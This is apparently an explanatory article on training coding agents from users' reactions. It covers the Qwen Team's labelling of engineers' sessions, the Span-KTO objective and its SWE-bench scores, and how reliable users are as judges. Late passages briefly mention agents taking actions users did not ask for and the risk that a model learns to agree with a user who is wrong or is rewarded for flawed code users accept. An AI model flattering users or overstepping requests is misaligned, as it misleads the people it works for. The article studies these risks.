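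ILF's annotators also had to work out what was wrong with a program, whereas in Cursor's example the error message already identifies the fault. A hint that the sum function should ignore negative numbers would have to come from someone or something that understood the request. Cursor also used hints for coding style and for how the model communicates, where the right answer is partly a matter of taste. It has not published a comparison of the model with and without the hints.

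Cursor has since developed a larger model, Grok 4.5, with SpaceXAI. Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens from real sessions between developers and agents, but it hasn't said whether users' reactions served as rewards. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026.

### How the Qwen Team labelled reactions

*The Verification Horizon* describes training on user feedback in more detail. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 work sessions in which senior engineers at its own company used a coding assistant. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds, where a round is one user message and the assistant's full response.

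The engineers rarely gave scores, so a Qwen model read each of their messages and labelled it as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the previous response. The model had to quote the words that supported its label and choose neutral when in doubt. "Okay" alone counted as neutral, while an error message from running the assistant's code normally counted as negative. Leaving out the opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers usually moved on to the next task when a response worked, so they praised less often than they complained.

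These shares depend on the labelling rules as well as on the users. In SWE-chat, another model classed about 46% of prompts to Claude Code as corrections, rejections or reports of failure, more than twice the share of negative reactions in the Qwen data. The two datasets differ in their developers, agents and label definitions.

Some positive labels reflect approval of a plan rather than of code. According to the Qwen Team's notes, this is true of five of the eight examples they print, as in "Option one is feasible, implement it".

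The labelling model also judged 98.9% of the reactions to be reasonable. This is weak evidence that the engineers were right about the code. The model saw the conversation but only summaries of the assistant's commands, so it often could not tell whether a program the user had accepted was correct.

### Favouring approved work over rejected work

The simplest way to use the sessions is plain fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate every response, however the user reacted. The Qwen Team compared this with several ways of handling the responses that users had rejected. The table gives the average score on three versions of SWE-bench.

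| Treatment of rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitate them like the others (plain fine-tuning) | 41.8% |
| Imitate them at 80% strength | 44.4% |
| Imitate them at 50% strength | 35.1% |
| Do not imitate them | 37.2% |
| Make them less probable (Span-KTO) | 47.8% |

Leaving out rejected responses made the model worse, probably because a response with one mistake also contains a lot of sound work, such as finding the right files. Giving them half weight did even worse than leaving them out, which is odd, though the scores may vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to the weights.

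The most successful method, Span-KTO, needs only a single approval or rejection, not a pair of answers to compare. It treats each response with a positive or negative label as one stretch of text, *S*. Let *r*_S be the logarithm of how many times more probable the stretch has become since training began, and let *z* be a running average of this number over the labelled stretches. Training tries to increase

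$$v(S)=\begin{cases}\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_S-z)\big) & \text{if the user approved } S\\[4pt] \sigma\big(\beta\,(z-r_S)\big) & \text{if the user rejected } S\end{cases}$$

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β controls how strongly the model responds. An approved stretch earns more as it becomes more probable than the average, and a rejected one earns more as it becomes less probable. The model continues to imitate neutral stretches in the ordinary way.

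If a stretch has 1,000 tokens, each of which has become 10% more probable, and *z* is still zero, then *r*_S is about 95. With β at 0.01, the value the team chose, *v* rises from 0.50 to 0.72 if the user approved the stretch and falls to 0.28 if the user rejected it. The curve flattens at both ends, so training gains little by pushing *r*_S to an extreme for any one stretch.

Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark of software tasks, compared with 14.8%. On a benchmark of how well agents follow instructions, it scored 67.4%, only slightly better than the 67.0% from giving approved responses more weight and rejected ones less.

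The team used the same SWE-bench scores to choose β and to pick the best saved version of each model to report, so some of the gain there may come from selection. Span-KTO still scored 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified with β halved and 56.4% with β doubled, which suggests that the improvement is real but may be smaller than 5.6 points. The team did not use the internal benchmark to choose β, but its tasks may resemble the work in the sessions, which would help explain the much larger gain on that benchmark.

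Tests graded the SWE-bench results, so the experiment shows that engineers' reactions contain useful information about whether code works. It does not show whether engineers preferred the new model. Cursor, by contrast, measured reactions but not correctness.

### Are users the most faithful judges?

The Qwen Team call users "the most faithful verifiers", and the complaints in their own data partly support this. Users reported misunderstandings in 21.1% of negative reactions, omissions in 8.9%, and actions they had not asked for in 6.3%, so over a third of complaints were about what the user wanted. In one, an engineer explained that the request concerned the text of a button in a pop-up window, not the button in the list. Only the person who made the request could settle that. Tests written from the original requests might have repeated such misunderstandings. Most of the other complaints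 concerned code that did not work, which users discover only by running or reading it.

SWE-chat provides indirect evidence that users accept code without checking it closely. In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when users and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the code may have been better or users may have checked it less. An automatic scan found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. A reward for kept edits would have favoured the first group, which had about three times as many reported problems per line.

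The scan can raise false alarms, and people may give different kinds of tasks to an agent that works alone. These users still objected to the agent's responses about as often as the others did. But users can object only to problems they notice, and the students in the 2024 study approved many wrong programs even though they were paid for correct verdicts.

Some faults appear too late to affect the signal. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of an edit, and SWE-chat follows code only until the user commits it, so neither can measure how often users discover a fault months later. The project histories that Yang and colleagues used to test review agents include bugs of this kind, found only after a change had been merged. A reward based on the first hour would count those changes as successes. Cursor expects clearer feedback as agents take on longer tasks, because users will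 judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should expose features that plainly fail, but not a security hole that nobody has attacked yet.

Users also reward more than correct code. Arena asks Code Arena's voters to consider "design, taste, and aesthetics" as well as whether an application works. This is reasonable for a web page, because users often want it to look good, but it is harder to defend when an attractive page hides a fault in how it stores data.

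In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 people replayed part of their own recorded sessions with three agents, while a model simulated the user. For eight of them, the way an agent worked with the user could also affect which one they preferred. One participant preferred an agent that "listened to what I had to say" to one that repeatedly made its own suggestions. Listening may well lead to better code, but an agent trained on such preferences could also learn to agree with a user who is wrong.
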